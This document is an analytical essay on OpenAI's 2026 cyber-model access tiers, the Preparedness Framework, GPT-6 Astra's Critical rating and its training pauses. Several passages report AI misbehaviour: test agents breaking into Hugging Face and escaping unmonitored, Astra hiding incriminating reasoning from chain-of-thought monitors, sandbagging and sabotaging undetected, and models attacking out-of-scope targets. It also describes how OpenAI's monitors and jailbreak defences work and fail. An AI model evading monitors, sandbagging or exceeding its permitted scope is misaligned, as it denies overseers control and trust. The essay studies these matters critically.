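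Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company calls High. High is one of two thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires of itself. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not advance it substantially. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff who review such results and advise its leadership, agreed that the larger model had not reached High in either area.

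This was a much better test than GPT-2 received. OpenAI tried to measure the worst that people could do with the model instead of waiting to see whether anyone misused it, and it used better training tools than most attackers have. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also designed the test and judged the result. The test also measured only what was possible with mid-2025 methods, and the weights will remain available to people with better ones.

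The comparison with other open models also deserves some suspicion. A developer can fairly say that a release adds little danger if a similar model is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each can release something slightly more capable than the last, and the total increase may be large even though each step is small. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar excuse for publishing research. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below High does not have this weakness, because High is a fixed level of danger.

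### Access by level of trust

Restricting a whole model is wasteful if most people want it for harmless work and a few abilities cause most of the danger. Cybersecurity adds a difficulty because defenders need the dangerous abilities too. A security tester often has to break into a system to show that a flaw is serious, and a model can't reliably tell from the request alone whether the system's owner has agreed. In 2026, OpenAI responded by making the model's behaviour depend on who is using it.

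OpenAI gives approved applicants access to models for security work through a programme called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels in August. Daybreak Blue offers the company's general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for security work, including building exploits, which are working demonstrations that someone can attack through a flaw. Applicants must prove their identity, accept limits on use, sign legal statements and agree to monitoring. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device for logging in, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in.

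The levels differ greatly on the most sensitive requests. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the classifiers around the model but leaves its trained refusals, so the trained refusals evidently blocked most of the requests in this test.

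Red customers got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refused fewer requests than Sol but was more skilful only in some respects. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI attributed the worse result to the model sometimes writing shorter reports.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the higher threshold in its framework. It received this rating because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI released the general model widely but limited its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers, with access for Daybreak Blue members to follow. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company considers high-risk.

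The company also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these tests consist of jailbreak attempts, they do not measure how often the model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use.

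An 8.5% failure rate would still be high if attackers could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may fail every time, but the calculation explains why OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring. Someone attacking a downloaded copy could make ten thousand attempts without anyone noticing.

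On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, and also rated it Critical. At first only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it, and all Red customers were to get it over the following weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI said the model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra did not refuse, so Red customers were now getting greater capability as well. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*).

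A less restricted model might also attack systems that its user has no permission to test. OpenAI checked for this by placing a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93% of tests without special instructions and in all tests with them. Without instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 94.49% of tests, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). This is a large improvement, but the test covers one kind of temptation in a simulated setting.

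### The cost to legitimate users

These restrictions also hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Users may be able to review a paused action and continue in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but tasks run through the API stop. OpenAI expected the checks to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately intended. It also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

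Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported in August that many defenders met high refusal rates across the frontier models. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, another test of exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, failing only one task. That implies a test of about 20 tasks, so the exact percentage means little. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

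Delays can be harmful in this work. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish some work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, so it is probably not typical, but it gives some idea of what a defender without Red access might be missing.

If attackers have other tools, a model's refusal to help hinders defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use any available model to look for it, while a defender has to find nearly every flaw. Restricting access makes sense if the restricted model is much better than anything attackers can get elsewhere, but it makes less sense as other models catch up.

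### How much time restrictions buy

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly Astra's cyber abilities between January and April 2027, and one comparable to GPT-6 Cyber between March and June.

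These dates are only a rough guide. Open models may match closed ones on a test and still do worse on long, messy tasks, and a developer of open models might decide to withhold a dangerous one. Restrictions may also lengthen the gap a little by making distillation harder, since competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. But a group that steals the weights or gets hold of an approved account doesn't have to wait.

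A head start of four to seven months is valuable if defenders use it well. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high-severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits in July with the same testing system. TechCrunch reported that the search cost $1.2 million, which comes to less than $1,300 per exploit. Many criminal groups could afford that once they had a comparable model, so defenders benefit from repairing the flaws first.

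Accounts differ on how many of these flaws had been repaired when OpenAI announced the model. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched all of them. But ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes, and Help Net Security writes only that Mozilla had fixed many of the Firefox flaws. The more cautious accounts seem more likely to be right, given how many patches people would have had to review. Users must then install the patches, which can take far longer than a few months in places such as power stations, where operators can't easily shut down the equipment.

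The programmer O'Shei (2026) objected in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricting access does not buy time for everyone. Large companies can get approved and check their own systems, but they depend on open-source software whose volunteer maintainers have no security budget. OpenAI has partly addressed this by searching open-source projects for vulnerabilities at its own expense. The maintainers still depend on OpenAI to choose their projects, and each batch of findings gives them more work.

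Delaying the release of text generators by a few months in 2019 gave the public time to become more sceptical. The benefit of delaying models with cyber abilities is easier to measure, because people can count the flaws repaired before attackers can find them. The benefit of a few months' delay is less clear for abilities against which there is no quick defence. If a model made it much easier to create biological weapons, for example, societies could not prepare for its open-weight successor with a software update.

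### Who decides who is trusted

Restricting access gives the developer power over other people. OpenAI decides which security firms get its best tools, which researchers can study its models and what counts as legitimate work. Its own staff can also use models that nobody else has. Solaiman saw the tension between concentrating power and reducing risk as central to choosing how to release a model.

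Some of OpenAI's rules give particular groups an advantage. Under an agreement covering federal, state, local and tribal bodies, the company has promised to approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue and charge it half price. A hospital in another country has to apply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an earlier scheme that did not allow approved customers to pass its benefits on to their own customers or build them into products, so a small business could not get them through its security supplier. The rule had good reasons behind it, since OpenAI cannot check people it does not know about, but it made direct approval by OpenAI more valuable.

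OpenAI also has a commercial interest here. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth cyber model of the year, and Shao describes security as an important part of the company's plan to sell more to businesses. A company that sells access to a scarce model can charge more for it, and may come to favour customers who pay well over those who would use it to protect the most people.

Competition limits this power somewhat, because an applicant whom OpenAI turns down can apply elsewhere. Anthropic gives approved users similar access through the Glasswing programme, and Google, through the Fairwind programme, offers approved defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. But all three are large American companies, and an applicant who looks risky to one may well look risky to the others.

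The short lag of open-weight models weakens both the case for restriction and the objection to it. If everyone can have an equivalent model within seven months, OpenAI's control over any ability is brief. But OpenAI will by then have a newer model, so the people it favours may always be a few months ahead of everyone else. That lead hardly matters for writing emails, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in other people's computers, particularly to a government that wanted to use the flaws for spying instead of reporting them.

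Independent researchers also complain that an interface only lets them put questions to a model, and that the developer may change or withdraw it halfway through a study. With the model's weights, they can examine how it works inside, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. If the developer also decides who gets early access, researchers may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. OpenAI chose the four groups that studied GPT-2 and negotiated the agreements they worked under.

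*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by researchers at Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or government auditors, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access to a model. Researchers would then not risk losing access over an unflattering result. A board could also pick people from fields or countries that the developer had overlooked.

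Such a board would not have to make models more available to attackers, so it is a more attractive remedy than publishing the weights. Its members would need to know enough to judge applicants quickly, and the developer would have to accept their decisions even when they were inconvenient. OpenAI could set up a board for Daybreak without waiting for a law, but researchers would still have reason to be careful about what they published as long as the company could abolish the board.

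## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its capability thresholds

OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities because it had rated the model Critical under its Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote for itself. The policy relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. A company can think about safeguards more calmly before it has a dangerous model to sell, but it has to keep to its decision once the model exists. OpenAI first had to do this at the Critical level with Astra.

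OpenAI published a trial version of the framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published version 3 by 1 December.

### Which dangers the framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned only with severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI follows an ability most closely, as a "tracked category", if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

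- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale described above.
- Net new: people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody can prevent it once the process has begun.

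OpenAI decided that three categories meet all five, and set two thresholds for each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
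| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than human scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented one. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs strong protection against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before release. One that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. For a model that reaches High in self-improvement, the table of thresholds lists only protection against theft.

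The second test for Critical self-improvement would give a late warning. As an example of the required speed, OpenAI describes going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. If the company waited three months to confirm that this pace was sustained, it would have built about three new generations of models before stopping.

Other abilities fall into "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not measure against thresholds. They include a model working for long periods without direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). OpenAI put some of them there because it did not yet understand them well enough to measure them. This is a reasonable way to run a testing programme, but it means OpenAI has fewer obligations to act on the dangers it understands least.

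### From test results to a decision

The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to large changes in how people can use an older one, such as publishing its weights. It also applies to AI agents that only employees use, if those agents substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI also applies the framework to a model still in development if it forecasts that the model could cause severe harm before release.

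Testing starts with automated evaluations, which OpenAI can run on every covered model. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to learn what a capable attacker could do with it. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

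OpenAI puts the results of its automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or, if the tests leave doubt, ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The SAG judges all the evidence together, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

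When a model crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that these safeguards work, and the risk that remains. They consider malicious users separately from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough.

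The SAG then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Nearly everything in the framework depends on this phrase, but OpenAI did not define it numerically. The group can recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI asks it to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In a later description of its reviews, from November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its conclusions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so outsiders can't be sure which ones the group sees.

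It is also unclear who does the work behind the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in basing safeguards on estimates of a model's capability. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A low estimate can therefore remove the monitoring that would have revealed the mistake.

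Testing is also risky, since the framework calls for a version of the model with its refusals largely removed. This is part of the California Attorney General's lawsuit against the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out protections during training and experiments, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these claims. A company can hardly learn what its model can do without removing refusals, so the complaint's claims about flawed containment and missing oversight are stronger.

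### What changed from the 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also had "low" and "medium" levels, which the company later dropped because they had played no part in its work. In version 2, OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from a broader category called model autonomy and made it a tracked category, reasoning that AI research could accelerate in a way that is hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. It moved the rest of model autonomy to the research categories. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks there, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get.

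The company also changed how it judges safeguards. It used to rerun the capability tests on the protected model and look for lower scores, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every question in a test appears harmless, but anyone who finds a jailbreak can still use its capabilities. Under Version 2, the company instead looks at evidence on each safeguard, such as how much effort testers needed to get past it.

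The most disputed change was the removal of persuasion. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions across society. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think that this excused the company. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

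Mowshowitz has the better argument about that extreme case. A model with such an ability could plausibly cause severe harm, for example by talking employees into giving up control of dangerous equipment. OpenAI's argument is more convincing for milder forms of influence, whose effects build up slowly and are hard to attribute to one model. But OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category, as it did with nuclear risks.

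In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It includes "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control" as risk tiers, alongside cyber offence and weapons. The company still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

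### The two clauses about Critical

The framework has an appendix with examples of suitable safeguards for the High threshold and ways to test them, but no such list for Critical. In all three categories, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

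In the other important clause, OpenAI stated that it had no Critical models and added that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". A reader of both clauses in 2025 would have expected the company to write the standard, publish it in a new version of the framework, and only then continue work on a Critical model.

The wording does not quite require this. OpenAI wrote that it "expected" an update, which is weaker than promising one, and did not say it would publish the safeguards it specified. It also put the instruction to halt in a column headed "guidelines". These details mattered little while no model was near the threshold.

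### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of tests and expert opinions. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI's announcement of the rating linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, so Astra reached Critical before the expected update.

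Until then, the Critical threshold "had remained theoretical", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The evidence for the rating came from benchmarks and specialists' work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

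Specialists then directed Astra at a browser and an operating system, both well protected. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser and reached the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary account to full control.

These results are impressive but do not literally show that Astra met the threshold. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have kept further evidence private, for instance because the flaws were still unpatched. Or it may have rounded up, following its own rule that test results are a lower bound. Either way, OpenAI does not seem to have rated Astra leniently, even though a High rating would have spared it trouble and delay.

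### Did development halt?

From 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some Astra training and tests met the requirements, while a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating.

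OpenAI could argue in its defence that on 7 August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. This defence is fairly weak, because the framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI could also argue that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it had arguably begun to do. Whether that defence works depends on what counts as specifying them.

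OpenAI isolated Astra's work from the internet more strictly, encrypted stored copies of the model, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems for investigation. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

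OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that new versions had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and that use was restricted at first. Such measures would probably have made a difference in July. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint.

### Were the safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It had to consider both misuse and the possibility that the model would attack something without being asked. It relied mainly on refusals, classifiers and restricted access to guard against misuse. To test Astra's own conduct, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Astra never went after these targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with its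 normal safeguards off, did so in 56% of the tests.

A result of zero is not conclusive, because a model that makes no attempt in 100 independent tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. Astra might also have recognised some tests as tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the tempting targets related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra set off alarms for more serious misbehaviour, though about half as many as Sol.

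A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

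OpenAI argued that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a fair point about Astra's usual behaviour, but monitoring is meant to protect against the times when the model doesn't behave well. The framework also requires the argument for a model's safeguards to hold up against any ability to undermine them that testers discover. Isolation and the detectors that look inside the model may have provided the missing protection, but OpenAI did not explain how it weighed them in its short public account of the launch.

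A standard written in advance would have helped outsiders judge Astra's results. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI could have set the share of sabotage attempts that monitors for a Critical model must catch when the model is trying to hide. Without such a figure for comparison, outsiders know only that the monitors sometimes failed and that OpenAI considered this acceptable.

The complaint that OpenAI judged itself by standards it had not published is largely correct. Before the release, OpenAI described many of its safeguards, some in detail, but it never said what result would have been bad enough to stop the release. On 18 August it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the company as working on a framework to codify its new practices.

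OpenAI had a conflict of interest, because it built the safeguards, chose the tests, decided what was good enough and stood to earn money from a favourable answer. Its conclusion that the safeguards were adequate may well have been right. It delayed the model, spent a lot on protecting it and disclosed an unwelcome finding about it on the day of release.

OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Under the framework, it brings in outside evaluators if it considers deeper testing necessary and they are available. In November it went further, signing agreements to give four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements came too late to influence Astra's release.

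### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI also planned for the possibility that another developer would release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that the world would then already be more dangerous, and that its own safeguards would reduce the danger by less. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its safeguard requirements for that kind of ability, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

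The third condition, meant to prevent a race to the bottom, is weak by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped half, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 51% and still be more protective. The first condition has to prevent such a reduction, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. If attackers can already use the rival's model, OpenAI may easily conclude that weakening its own safeguards changes little. It used the same reasoning about small additional risks when it released gpt-oss.

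The requirement of public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the conditions, because customers, journalists and governments could object. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in the posts announcing Astra's rating and release. Rivals can also influence decisions under another part of the framework. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards they are known to have, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

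Anthropic, which faces the same competition, changed its own policy in February 2026. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

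OpenAI's exception depends on what a rival has released and how poorly the rival has safeguarded it, while Anthropic's depends on its own position in the race and so could apply even if every competitor were careful. In a close race no company keeps a significant lead for long, so Anthropic's exception might apply most of the time. Bostrom's worry about a leader with only a month's advantage therefore applies to Anthropic's policy.

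Anthropic's change is still defensible. A company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one, and a promise that it would break under pressure misleads people who rely on it. With an honest conditional promise, governments at least know that they cannot leave the matter to the companies. The change has not kept Anthropic from slowing down, since the company later postponed the early training of its next model. OpenAI, whose policy still required it to halt at Critical, continued part of Astra's development. Judging by 2026, the two companies' written policies were a poor guide to when they would stop.

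### How outsiders rate the framework

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each policy on 65 criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and no competitor scored much higher than OpenAI.

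They calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practice already found in any of the twelve documents. This helps answer the objection that such criteria are unrealistic for AI, at least up to that level. The most common gaps included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear thresholds for pausing development. OpenAI's framework has the first gap, since it defines severe harm in numbers but sets no limit on how likely that harm may be. It does better on the second, with its instruction to halt development at Critical, although the Astra case showed how much discretion that instruction left.

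A rating of this kind measures documents, so a company that ignores its policy could score higher than a careful company with a vague one. The percentages also depend on which criteria the raters chose and how they weighted them, so a difference of a few points between companies means little.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) drew a harsher conclusion, stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined which actions version 2 requires, encourages, allows or rules out, and found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of known AI risks and allows the chief executive to release systems with very dangerous capabilities.

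The framework's text supports their second point. The chief executive makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, though the board can reverse him. But a guarantee is a very demanding standard that any voluntary policy would probably fail, because the company can always change the policy. Their conclusion is about what the text requires OpenAI to do. In practice, the framework gave OpenAI a reason to put safeguards on Astra, and OpenAI put many in place.

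Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave a more mixed assessment soon after version 2 appeared. He thought it was clearer than the old version about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risk of a misaligned model inside the company. But OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so in his view the document "isn't much of a commitment". The decision to release Astra depended on this unspecified level of confidence.

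### The case for flexible rules

The best defence of the framework is that nobody in 2025 knew how to write good rules for the models of 2026. OpenAI calls the framework a living document, to be reviewed at least once a year. Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In its September post on them, OpenAI wrote that AI companies would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. An AI developer may have to deal with an ability that no earlier model had, without the decades of experience with similar machines that aircraft engineers can rely on.

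In the tests of Astra, for example, defining Critical as a certain score on ExploitBench would have made the result doubtful, because the training data may have been contaminated. Because OpenAI had defined Critical in words, it could build a newer test and ask specialists what the model did to real software. A rigid rule could also have required safeguards that turned out to be useless. Flexible rules can still prompt action. The framework had already led OpenAI to prepare in June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology.

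But this argument supports flexibility about tests and safeguards much more than flexibility about procedure. OpenAI could promise to publish its standard some weeks before it releases a Critical model, or to have an outside group confirm that the model meets it, without knowing in advance what the model will be able to do. If the standard turned out to be wrong, OpenAI could revise it and explain why. OpenAI already knew enough to make such a promise for Astra, though keeping it would have taken more time.

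OpenAI has begun to argue for agreeing on safeguards in advance. In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki called on developers to agree on common measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed that the first common threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Version 2 of the framework has no such threshold, and OpenAI released Astra even though the model had become harder to monitor.

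They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate it often and with little compute, so it might give earlier warning than elaborate tests of hacking or biology. But perplexity is only loosely related to the dangers that matter. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning, and in how faithfully their written reasoning reflects what they are doing.

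## Pausing training and holding back finished models

OpenAI interrupted work on its strongest models several times in 2026, and stopped something different each time. A pause can mean suspending a single training run or stopping nearly all of a company's research, so outsiders need to know which work stopped, who ordered it, and what evidence the company wanted before resuming.

### Stopping training, internal use or release

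Pausing training keeps a model from becoming more capable. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run and later continue from the last copy. They can also stop one kind of training and continue another. OpenAI's pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which models often write and run code. During pre-training, a model only learns to predict existing data, so it has much less opportunity to do damage.

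Halting a training run does not stop testers and other employees from running existing copies of the model (inference). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and halting training alone would not have prevented that. Pausing internal use would have, but that is more disruptive because researchers rely on the models for their own work. Such a pause can be limited to certain uses. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, applies only to using a new model in research on future ones.

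Withholding a finished model keeps customers from misusing it, but the company's staff may still use it, and the company can train a successor from the same starting point. This form of restraint is the easiest for outsiders to notice, because a product they expected does not appear.

### The summer pauses at OpenAI

On 20 July, when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. Some work resumed under new controls, and some had to wait for further changes.

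The two-week pause that made the news covered RL on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI announced the pause after it had ended, and its posts don't include the dates or who ordered it. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It first did smaller-scale training and tests to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, then restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

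OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. This was sensible, because people who study misbehaving models have to run them, and a blanket pause would have held up their work too. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research". A spokesperson therefore exaggerated in saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026).

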